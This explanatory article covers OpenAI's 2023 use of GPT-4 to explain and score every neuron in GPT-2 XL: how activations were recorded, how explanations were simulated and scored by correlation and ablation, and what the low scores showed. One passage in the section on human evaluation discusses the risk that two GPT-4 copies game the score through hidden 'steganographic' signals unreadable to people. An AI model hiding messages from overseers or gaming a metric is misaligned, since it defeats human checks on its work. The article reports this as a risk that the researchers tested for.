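# Automated explanation scores for all neurons in GPT-2 XL

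## Neurons in GPT-2 XL and how they were studied before 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI published a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, its 2019 language model. GPT-4, then its newest model, wrote all 307,200 explanations and scored each one by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Most scored poorly. The project belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their output. It pursued an old hope in that field, which was to go through a network neuron by neuron and write down what each one responds to. Researchers had tried this by hand for years on small samples and had difficulty.

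GPT-2 is a family of four transformers, the type of network behind most language models since. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the family in the 2019 paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and trained it on about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The largest version is commonly called GPT-2 XL, though it is just "GPT-2" in both the 2019 paper and the 2023 announcement. It has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The parameter count is 1,542 million in the paper and 1,558 million in an August 2019 update from OpenAI, and the second figure matches the published architecture. OpenAI was worried about misuse, so it released the smaller versions first and the full model in November 2019.

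### What one neuron computes

GPT-2 XL keeps a running state for each token, a list of 1,600 numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the state at "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's state separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. *Neuropsychology of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), a study built on OpenAI's released data, reports 6,400 neurons per layer, four times the length of the state. The 48 layers therefore have 307,200 neurons in total.

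A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its input. It multiplies each of the 1,600 numbers (after a rescaling step) by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

z = w · x + b

The sum then goes through a fixed curve called the GELU (Gaussian error linear unit). *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 such functions, gives the formula as GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve is below z. A large positive sum passes through almost unchanged (2 becomes 1.95), and a negative one ends up close to zero (−1 becomes −0.16, and −3 becomes −0.004). *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the curve as a smoother alternative to the older ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. GPT-2's code uses a close approximation that takes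 less computation.

The neuron's output is its activation, one number per token. A text of a thousand tokens gives a thousand activations for each neuron, and an explanation of the neuron has to account for them. The activation can depend on earlier words as well as the current one, because attention has already mixed information from earlier words into the running state.

The neuron has a second set of 1,600 weights for output. The model multiplies them by the activation and adds the result to the running state, together with the contributions of the layer's other 6,399 neurons. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a lookup table. The input weights are a key, which determines what the neuron responds to, and the output weights are a value, which makes some next tokens more likely than others. In the paper's illustration,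 a key matches texts that describe a stretch of time and end in "a", and the corresponding value makes "while" more likely. Each neuron has 3,200 weights across the two sets. In GPT-2 XL these total about 983 million, nearly two thirds of the model's weights, so explaining what the neurons do would explain a good part of the model.

### Reading neurons by hand

The model's weights are unlabeled numbers, so researchers mostly studied neurons through examples. They ran a large body of text through the model, recorded a neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where it was highest. If those passages were all about television, they described it as a television neuron.

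The method came to language models from image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied Inception v1, an image classifier, and wrote that thousands of hours spent on individual neurons had convinced them that the typical neuron is understandable. For a family of neurons that seemed to detect curves, they gave seven lines of evidence rather than relying on top examples alone. They generated images that activated the neurons as strongly as possible and drew artificial curves at known angles. When they rotated photographs, one neuron became inactive as its neighbour became active. They also traced the weights into and out of the neurons, and set weights by hand to build curve detectors that behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that they might still have missed a rare second trigger.

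Geva and colleagues studied a language model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, 65,536 in all, and drew 10 neurons at random from each layer. Graduate students in natural language processing read the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most and noted any pattern that appeared in at least three. They found a pattern for every neuron sampled. A neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in the word "substitutes", one in the sixth to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last to passages about TV shows. The patterns mostly concerned wording in the lower layers and subject matter in the upper ones. Between 65 and 80 percent of the fragments fitted some pattern.

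This is some evidence that neurons are readable, but three fragments in 25 is a weak requirement, only one person judged each neuron, and the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A neuron with three or four patterns may or may not have a description that covers them all. The students also saw only each neuron's top 25 fragments. At a typical position in a text, between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer of this model were active, so the average neuron must be active at no fewer than a tenth of all positions, or at least ten million in a training text of about 100 million tokens.

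Inspecting neurons by hand was also slow. Geva and colleagues' 160 neurons were about a quarter of one percent of their model. Even at a quick five minutes per neuron, one person working full-time would need almost 13 years to get through GPT-2 XL, which was a small model by 2023. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that manual inspection "doesn't scale well" to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Most researchers had not tried to cover every neuron. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (February 2023), a survey, noted that the methods it had reviewed up to that point all covered only a limited number of top-ranked neurons, the ones most relevant to what the researchers were looking for.

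### The same unit, a different dataset

The method also had a weakness that more readers would not have fixed. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in which a single unit can appear to encode one simple concept when it really encodes something far more complex. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* summarises the finding by saying that what a unit seems to encode depends on the quirks of the dataset researchers use.

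For example, a unit might respond to both song titles and dated events. Its top sentences might all contain song titles in a collection of music reviews, but all report dated events in a collection of history articles. Each pattern would be real within its own collection, but it would be a mistake to treat either one as the whole meaning of the unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the datasets, since any ordinary collection of text covers only a small part of possible English. Sorting by activation finds only the strongest examples in that collection. If it contains no song titles, reading those examples won't reveal that the unit responds to song titles. The same effect appeared in weighted combinations of units as well as in single units.

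The result does not necessarily apply to GPT-2 XL's neurons, since BERT is a different model and the geometry of its internal space partly explains the result. The same problem could still affect any interpretation based on top examples from a single source, because a neat description may fit the source better than it fits the neuron.

### Several meanings in one neuron

Some neurons have no single meaning, whatever the dataset. Olah and colleagues' best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the idea that it detects a subtle visual property shared by cats and cars, because images generated to excite it contained recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets. A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is called polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if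 the texts that strongly activate it fall into more than one group, each with its own concept.

Language models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such neurons make it hard to follow a computation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

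The leading hypothesis for why training produces this is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a car in the picture". Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in Inception v1. One layer has a dedicated car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom and windows on top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

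Superposition is possible because a network can represent a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction and represent far more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. The interference causes little trouble when features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because two that overlap will seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in networks small enough to understand completely, such as one that had to represent five features in two dimensions, and found that sparse features lead to superposition and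 to polysemantic neurons.

If the hypothesis is right, directions are a better thing to explain than neurons, but someone has to find them first. The tool that became standard for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units drawn from a large learned set. In Bricken and colleagues' notation, it approximates the list of activations x as

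x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a learned direction, each f says how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training punishes the autoencoder for errors in the reconstruction and also for the total size of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues used it on a layer of 512 neurons and looked most closely at a set of 4,096 directions. Their paper appeared in October 2023, five months after OpenAI's explanations.

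It also contains a warning against treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. Suppose a model has one neuron that can only be on or off, and there are four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model gets that case right and has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average prediction error (cross-entropy) of about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error falls to about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the neuron that responds to two features, even though the model has only one neuron and so can't spread a feature over several.

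Some polysemantic neurons can still be described briefly, such as one that responds to "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs". This becomes harder as the list grows, and a list is no help when the neuron carries small shares of too many features. OpenAI's announcement also raises the possibility that a neuron might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for.

### What nobody had counted

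By early 2023, published opinions differed. Geva and colleagues had found a pattern in every neuron they sampled, while *Toy Models of Superposition* reported that in large language models it "seems rare" for a neuron to correspond to a clean feature. Neither gives a usable number. They contradict each other less than they seem to, since a neuron can show a pattern in three of its top 25 texts and still be far from clean.

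In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic came closest to measuring what share of neurons can be described in words. People judged MLP neurons in randomised, blinded tests, without knowing which model each neuron came from. A neuron passed if, on quick investigation, it seemed to respond to a property of the input that could be put into words. *Softmax Linear Units* reports that changing the activation function substantially raised the share that passed, with little or no loss in the model's performance, so the share evidently depends on how the model is built. These quick judgements are weaker evidence than showing that a description predicts what the neuron does on text the judge has not seen. It was still unknown what share of the neurons in a complete language model, tested one by one, could be described in a short phrase.

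## How GPT-4 explained and scored each neuron

To find out how many neurons a short phrase can describe, OpenAI needed a way to test descriptions without a person checking each one. Ten of its researchers published a method on 9 May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The method assumes that a good explanation should let a reader who knows nothing else about the neuron predict its activations on new text. Nick Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 for the explanations, and William Saunders devised the way of simulating and scoring them.

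GPT-4 explained and simulated the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the subject model. As the explainer, it read examples of a neuron's activity and wrote a short description. As the simulator, it read only that description and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

### Recording the activations

OpenAI drew 64-token excerpts at random from GPT-2 XL's training text, ran them through the model and recorded each neuron's activation at each token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of excerpts as 60,000, while *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, gives 50,000. That makes 3.8 or 3.2 million tokens, and about a trillion activations either way. The difference hardly affects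 the explanations, which use only the excerpts that activate each neuron most strongly.

An excerpt of 64 tokens is roughly 50 words. GPT-2 XL can take in 1,024 tokens at once, so excerpts this short would be unlikely to reveal that a neuron tracks something over a whole page.

For each neuron, OpenAI ranked the 64-token excerpts by their highest activation on any single token, so an excerpt could rank at the top even if the neuron was inactive on the other 63 tokens.

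Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4 then received the top five excerpts, and Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, also give five. Atkinson and Feucht write that OpenAI used the top 20. Both numbers can be right if OpenAI kept 20 excerpts per neuron and showed GPT-4 only five, leaving 15 for uses such as scoring.

### Writing the explanation

Before showing GPT-4 a neuron's activations, OpenAI set negative values to zero, which loses very little because GELU never goes below about −0.17. It then rescaled the rest so that the neuron's maximum became 10, and converted them to whole numbers. If a neuron's highest activation is 5.0, an activation of 2.6 becomes 5 and one of 0.2 becomes 0, so GPT-4 doesn't see weak activity.

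The prompt began with worked examples from other neurons, each with its activations and a finished explanation. The excerpts for the neuron being explained came next, with a token, a tab and the token's activation on each line. Lee and colleagues point out that this layout takes four times as many tokens as the plain text. Their prompts averaged 2,338 tokens, including the worked examples, and most of the models they used had a limit of around 4,096. They also thought the layout was hard for people to read because numbers interrupt the text at every word.

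GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It could compare tokens within an excerpt because the excerpts included activations of zero. It had no excerpts in which similar words appeared without activating the neuron, and none in which the neuron was only moderately active.

OpenAI had tried alternatives, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, explanations written from top excerpts did better than those written from random ones. Pichat and colleagues add that using more than five excerpts did not help significantly and that including tokens with lower activations lowered scores. These comparisons depend on the text used for scoring, because an explainer that has read top excerpts has an advantage if half of that text also consists of top excerpts.

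### Simulating the neuron

As the simulator, GPT-4 received the explanation and an excerpt in the same layout, one token per line, but with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. Its instructions were to predict the neuron's activation on each token, on the scale from 0 to 10, and they included a note that most activations would be 0.

OpenAI did not simply take GPT-4's best guess. Like GPT-2, GPT-4 assigns a probability to each possible next token, so OpenAI could read how likely it considered each number from 0 to 10. After rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1, OpenAI used their expected value as the prediction:

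s = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 10·p₁₀

Suppose GPT-4 assigns a probability of 50 percent to 0, 20 percent to 6 and 30 percent to 8. The prediction is then 0 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. Using only the most probable value would give 0 and ignore the 50 percent probability that the neuron is active.

OpenAI got the predictions for a whole excerpt from one request, so scoring every neuron on ten excerpts takes about 3 million requests. Asking about one token at a time would take almost 197 million, because ten excerpts contain 640 tokens.

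This works because a language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in its input, even where the next token is already given. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the complete excerpt, with all its "unknown" entries, and looked up the probabilities it assigned to the numbers at each of those positions, without having it generate any text. After a column of "unknown" entries, a model tends to predict another one. To counter this, the worked examples started with "unknown" and switched to real numbers partway through, so there was always some chance that a number came next.

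Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that at each token, GPT-4 could use only the text up to that point. GPT-2 XL's neurons have the same restriction, so the comparison is fair in that respect. GPT-4 also could not see its own earlier predictions or the neuron's true activations on earlier tokens.

Outside researchers could not easily repeat this step because OpenAI's public interface did not provide token probabilities for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues instead used a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, as their simulator.

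### The correlation score

Each neuron now had two lists of numbers, the true activations and the simulated ones. OpenAI compared them with the Pearson correlation, a standard measure of how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Chen gives the formula that OpenAI's released code uses:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here a is the true activation at a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The sums run over all tokens in the scoring excerpts. A score of 1 means the simulated values follow the true ones perfectly, apart from a change of scale. A score near 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative score means the simulated values tend to be high where the true ones are low.

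OpenAI pooled the tokens of all the excerpts and calculated a single correlation, instead of averaging the correlations of individual excerpts. Many random excerpts contain nothing that the neuron responds to, so a correlation calculated on one of them alone would reflect only tiny fluctuations around zero. Pooling makes these excerpts useful, because a simulator that predicts low values there and high values elsewhere gets a higher correlation.

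For example, suppose a neuron's explanation is "references to television" and the text has eight tokens instead of 640. The simulator correctly predicts a strong activation on "television", but it also predicts a little activity on "show", where there is none, and fails to predict weak activity on "sponsors".

| Token | True (a) | Simulated (s) | a − ā | s − s̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
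| The | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1 | 1.25 |
| new | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1 | 1.25 |
| television | 8 | 6 | 6.75 | 5 | 33.75 |
| show | 0 | 2 | −1.25 | 1 | −1.25 |
| had | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1 | 1.25 |
| sponsors | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | −1 | −0.75 |
| last | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1 | 1.25 |
| year | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1 | 1.25 |

The true activations average 1.25 and the simulated ones average 1. The products in the last column add up to 38. The squared deviations add up to 55.5 for the true activations and 32 for the simulated ones, so

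r = 38 / √(55.5 × 32) ≈ 0.90

Nearly nine tenths of the numerator comes from the word "television". A simulator that gets the largest activations right can be wrong about weaker or rarer cases and still score well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later examined this weakness in an audit of the highest-scoring explanations.

The simulator missed the height of the peak too, with a 6 where the true value was 8, but this had no effect on the score in itself. Correlation ignores scale. If we multiply every simulated value by a positive number α and add a constant β, the average changes in the same way, and each deviation becomes

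(αs + β) − (αs̄ + β) = α(s − s̄)

The numerator and denominator are now both α times as large, so r stays the same. Halving the simulated values in the example, to 3 for "television" and 1 for "show", still gives 0.90.

This allows GPT-4's predictions, which run from 0 to 10, to be compared directly with the true activations, which are in the neuron's own units. OpenAI also had a calibration step that converted the predictions into those units. Chen proves that this step cannot change the score as long as it fits a straight line with a positive slope. Stretching the predictions unevenly does change the score. In the example, squaring the simulated values leaves the tokens in the same order but raises r from 0.90 to about 0.96.

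The square of the score is the share of the variation in the true activations that the simulated activations can account for after the best possible rescaling. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 64 percent, which fits OpenAI's statement that, according to GPT-4, explanations scoring at least 0.8 account for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior".

A low score is harder to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, the simulator may have applied a correct explanation badly, or the neuron may have no short description. Lee and colleagues attribute the many low scores partly to neurons without a simple function and partly to failures of the method, but readers cannot tell from the score alone which cause applies.

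### Whether GPT-4 had already read the scoring excerpts

A test on the same excerpts that GPT-4 had explained would be much weaker, since an explanation could do well by naming the words in them. Published accounts disagree about which excerpts the test used. Lee and colleagues write that the simulator worked on unseen excerpts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a paper about sparse autoencoders, also describes the method as using held-out text. Pichat and colleagues, however, write that GPT-4 predicted activations for the same 64-token sequences.

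Lee and colleagues are probably right, because they ran OpenAI's code themselves, whereas Pichat and colleagues only reused the recorded activations for a different purpose. If OpenAI did keep 20 top excerpts per neuron, it also had plenty left for scoring.

The top excerpts for explaining and for scoring are separate, but they come from the same end of one ranking of one collection of text, so the test is not fully independent. Holding some of them back therefore does not protect against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

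### Choosing the text to score on

OpenAI picked the scoring excerpts in two ways. Random-only scoring uses only random excerpts, while top-and-random scoring uses half random excerpts and half from among those that activate the neuron most. The scores OpenAI released for individual neurons are top-and-random scores. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), which applied OpenAI's code to other models, used five random excerpts for random-only scoring, and five top and five random excerpts for top-and-random scoring.

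Random-only scoring measures how well an explanation predicts the neuron's activations on text like the model's training data, with each kind of passage appearing about as often as it normally does. But a small random sample may contain nothing that activates the neuron. Zhang and Wang give the example of a unit that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and so is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens. Five random excerpts contain 320 tokens, so the chance of even one such mention is roughly 3 percent. The other 97 percent of the time, a perfect explanation and a useless one would both be tested on text that never activates the unit.

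A much larger random sample would solve this, but each extra excerpt requires another GPT-4 request for every neuron. Adding top excerpts takes fewer requests because they guarantee that the sample includes strong activations.

Atkinson and Feucht give another reason, which involves polysemantic neurons. Such a neuron may have no short explanation that works on all text, and a low random-only score would then be weak evidence about GPT-4's skill as an explainer. OpenAI still wanted to know whether the method would work if researchers found a way around this problem. Top excerpts give some indication because they may all involve just one of the neuron's meanings, and an explanation that covers only that meaning can then score well. A high top-and-random score therefore does not show that a neuron has only one meaning.

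The two methods can give quite different results. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, a 12-layer GPT-2 model averaged 0.063 with top-and-random scoring and 0.027 with random-only scoring, a difference due only to the choice of excerpts. The scores themselves are not comparable with OpenAI's because that work used much smaller models than GPT-4 as explainer and simulator.

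Top-and-random scoring tends to accept explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, illustrates this with a unit that responds to the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explanation is only "the word 'stop'". In the top excerpts, the unit is most active where "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", so the simulator correctly predicts activity there. It would wrongly predict activity for phrases such as "bus stop", but five random excerpts will seldom contain one.

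The effect can be large. Suppose the five top excerpts each contain one "don't stop", the unit's activation is 10 there and 0 everywhere else, and the simulator predicts 10 for every "stop". If the random excerpts don't contain "stop", the broad explanation gets a perfect score of 1. If they contain one "bus stop", the score is still about 0.91. But in a very large random sample where nine out of ten uses of "stop" follow a word other than "don't", the correlation is only about 0.32.

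Missing a real activation lowers the score more, on average, than predicting one that isn't there, because the top excerpts ensure that the sample includes tokens where the neuron is active, but nothing ensures that it includes tokens where the explanation wrongly predicts activity. Partly for this reason, *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* reports both top-and-random and random-only scores, using the latter to check that a neuron stays inactive on irrelevant text. Later work, including Chen's, examined whether mixing top and random excerpts lets a predictor score well without using the explanation.

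### Putting the simulated activations into the model

A correlation measures whether predictions resemble the neuron's activations, but not whether the differences affect GPT-2 XL's output. A neuron might activate strongly on a token where it barely affects the output, and more weakly on one where it changes the next word. Bills and colleagues therefore also defined an ablation score, named after the practice of removing or replacing part of a network to observe the effect.

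The idea is to run GPT-2 XL with the neuron's true activations replaced by the simulated ones. If the explanation captures what matters about the neuron, the model should go on making nearly the same predictions. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

In this formula, x is a text and m(x) is the normal output of GPT-2 XL, a set of probabilities for the next token at every position. The term m(x, n = s(x)) is the output when the simulated activations replace those of neuron n, and m(x, n = μ) is the output when the neuron's activation is set to its average, μ, on every token. E is the average over texts.

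AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the positions in the text. It measures the difference between two sets of probabilities P and Q by comparing both with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart.

The denominator of the fraction is how much the model's predictions change when a constant average replaces the neuron's activations, which removes all information about when the neuron is active. The numerator is how much the predictions change when the simulated activations replace them instead. If the constant average shifts the predictions by 0.010 and the simulated activations shift them by 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, meaning that the explanation preserves 60 percent of the effect that would otherwise be lost. A score of 1 means that the output does not change, 0 means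 that the explanation is no better than the constant, and a bad explanation can score below 0.

Unlike the correlation, this score depends on the scale of the predictions, because GPT-2 XL will behave differently if a neuron's activations are all half as large as they should be. The predictions have to be in the neuron's own units before they go into the model, so calibration can change the score.

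Atkinson and Feucht call the ablation score the gold standard, but it takes more compute because it needs the same GPT-4 simulation as the correlation score, plus additional runs of GPT-2 XL for each neuron. OpenAI therefore mostly used the correlation score and checked it against the ablation score. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable proxy. Elsewhere in their notes they describe the ablation score as "proposed but not used", which is an overstatement, since Jeff Wu did the initial ablation experiments and Dan Mossing did the final ones, according to the list of contributions in the paper by Bills and colleagues. The released score for each neuron is still a correlation, so it can be wrong about a particular neuron even if it works reasonably well overall.

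An explanation could get a perfect ablation score without describing what the neuron does for the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Such a neuron might help the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. The explanation "periods" would predict the activations equally well in both cases, and putting the predicted activations back into the model would preserve the neuron's effect without revealing what it was.

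### Asking people

The other check dealt with a risk of using GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. The explainer could write descriptions that score well because they help the simulator predict activations, but that make no sense to a person. Atkinson and Feucht call this "steganography", the term for hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one.

OpenAI hired contractors to evaluate explanations, and Steven Bills ran the experiments. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred the explanations that scored higher. This makes it unlikely that high scores mostly came from hidden signals between the two copies of GPT-4. But people can prefer one explanation to another even when neither describes the neuron well, so their preferences are evidence only about which explanation is better.

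## What the scores showed

Most of GPT-4's explanations predicted very little of the neurons' activations. OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" scored poorly, and Pichat and colleagues reported an average score of about 0.15 over GPT-2 XL's neurons. Chen checked the average in 2026 on 400 neurons from the released data and got 0.160.

Chen's figure comes from top-and-random scoring, which tends to give higher scores. Atkinson and Feucht call the scores "quite low" in general but the top-and-random ones "more encouraging". On ordinary text, the average explanation probably scored below 0.15.

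OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, about 0.33 percent of the model's 307,200 neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports about 1,700 such neurons in the released data, or 0.55 percent.

The two counts are consistent, since 1,700 is also "over 1,000", but rounding down that far would be odd, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives no reason for the difference. OpenAI may have counted before the data was final. Lee and colleagues mention that the published explanations went through extra refining steps, which could have raised some of their scores above 0.8. Other accounts give the figure as 1,000 without the "over", including Pichat and colleagues and a news report, The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*.

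### What a high or low score means

Squaring the scores turns them into shares of the variation in a neuron's activations.

| Score | Share of variation | Where it falls among the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2% | About the average |
| 0.35 | 12% | Every layer has at least 20 neurons above this |
| 0.72 | 52% | About 1.5% of neurons score higher |
| 0.80 | 64% | Between 0.33% and 0.55% score this or higher |

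The entry for 0.35 follows from Lee and colleagues' sampling of 20 neurons above that score from each of the 48 layers. The entry for 0.72 comes from Atkinson and Feucht, who report that a score of 0.718 was higher than those of roughly 98.5 percent of neurons.

The 2 percent is the share for a neuron with an average score. The average share over all neurons must be somewhat larger, because squaring gives high scores more weight. If half the neurons scored 0 and half scored 0.3, the average score would be 0.15, but the average share would be 4.5 percent.

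Suppose a neuron is fully active on 20 of 640 tokens and inactive on the rest, and the simulator also predicts full activity on 20 tokens and none on the rest. To score about 0.8, it has to get 16 of the 20 right. If it gets three or four right, it scores about 0.15. Random guessing would get fewer than one right on average, so an explanation that scores 0.15 contains some information about the neuron, but not much.

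Even a score of 0.8 has a limited meaning. OpenAI described it only in terms of "top-activating behavior", which The Decoder shortened to activation behavior in general. The difference matters because top-activating excerpts are rare in the text but make up half of the scoring sample. If OpenAI kept 20 of 50,000 excerpts for each neuron, they are 0.04 percent of the text. OpenAI also warned that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the kind it had used, because they describe a correlation without the mechanism that produces it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 audit, later found frequent errors among the high-scoring explanations.

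The explanations did much better when people rated them than when they were scored by simulation. Five co-authors on Lee and colleagues' paper rated explanations from 1 to 5 while looking at the neurons' recorded activations, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. All the neurons had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. The explanations that GPT-4 wrote from OpenAI's original prompt averaged 4.37. When Lee and colleagues tested such explanations by simulation, on neurons drawn from the same group, the average score was only 0.23. A description can seem to fit a neuron's strongest examples and still predict little of its activations from token to token. This may also be why Geva and colleagues' students found a pattern in every neuron they examined.

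The 0.23 is surprisingly low for neurons that had all scored above 0.35 before. Lee and colleagues' weaker simulator probably doesn't account for the whole drop. Their average on randomly chosen neurons was 0.12, about a fifth to a quarter below the averages from OpenAI's data. The same reduction would have left the better neurons at 0.26 or more.

According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, each score is based on ten excerpts, five top-activating and five random. Some neurons will score well because the excerpts suited their explanations by chance, and these will tend to score lower on a second test with different excerpts. They presumably include some of the neurons that scored above 0.8.

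### Later layers and larger models

OpenAI found that scores fell from the early layers of GPT-2 XL to the later ones. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were in the early layers.

Scores probably fell most steeply over the first few layers. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for layer 10, about the same as for the whole model, although more than three quarters of the layers come after it. If scores had fallen steadily, layer 10 would have been well above the overall average.

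Researchers using other methods found the same trend. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes work by Foote and colleagues (2023), who represented each neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. The graphs predicted activations well in early layers and gradually less well in later ones. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 explain directions in BERT. Atkinson and Feucht note that these scores also got worse in later layers, so the trend is not limited to single neurons or to OpenAI's way of scoring.

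One likely reason is that neurons in early layers tend to respond to particular words, as Geva and colleagues found in their model. An explanation such as "the word 'substitutes'" gives the simulator the exact token. "Passages about TV shows" may be just as accurate, but the simulator still has to predict which tokens in the passage will activate the neuron, and by how much.

OpenAI also tried the method on subject models of different sizes, and larger models scored worse. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. OpenAI suggested that this happens because later layers are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers (the four versions of GPT-2 have 12, 24, 36 and 48), so a larger share of their neurons would be in the layers that are hard to explain. If depth were the only cause, the early layers of a large model should score about as well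 as those of a small one.

This trend was bad news for OpenAI, which hoped eventually to interpret its largest models and find safety problems in them before and after release. GPT-2 XL was tiny by comparison. More capable explainers raised the scores, but Atkinson and Feucht describe that improvement as slow.

### Comparison with a lookup table and with people

OpenAI compared GPT-4's explanations with a much simpler method that predicts activations without an explanation or a simulator. For each neuron, Dan Mossing made a table of its average activation on each token in the vocabulary. The prediction for each token in a new text is that token's average in the table, regardless of the words around it.

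The table is a hard baseline to beat for neurons that respond to single words, because no other rule based only on the current token can achieve a higher correlation on the text used to build it. Its score therefore indicates how much of a neuron's activity depends on the current token alone, and an explanation has to describe something about the context to score higher.

For example, Pichat and colleagues mention a neuron that OpenAI called "hypothetical had". It responds to "had" in passages about how things could have been different, such as "if I had known". Suppose "had" makes up one percent of a text, and the neuron is fully active on one in ten instances of the word and inactive everywhere else. The table gives every "had" the same small value, so its predictions correlate with the true activations at only about 0.31. An explanation that mentions the hypothetical context could in principle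 score 1.

OpenAI also had GPT-4 write explanations from the top entries in the table instead of from excerpts. These entries list the tokens that activated the neuron most on average, without the sentences they came from. If such an explanation scores lower than the table itself, GPT-4 lost information when it put the table into words, or the simulator lost it when applying the explanation. If an explanation written from excerpts scores higher, the context was probably useful.

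Comparing neurons with the token baselines helped OpenAI find some that do more than recognise words. In the list of contributions, Bills and colleagues credit Mossing with finding many of these non-trivial neurons this way.

OpenAI paid contractors to write explanations to see how much better than GPT-4 an explainer could do. The contractors' explanations were better than GPT-4's, but according to Pichat and colleagues they also scored low.

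Some of the low scores were due to GPT-4, since people did better at the same task. But replacing it with a person would not have solved the problem. Some of the remaining difficulty may have come from the simulator, the model that had to apply each explanation. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger simulators did better but still did worse than people, so even a good human explanation may have lost points.

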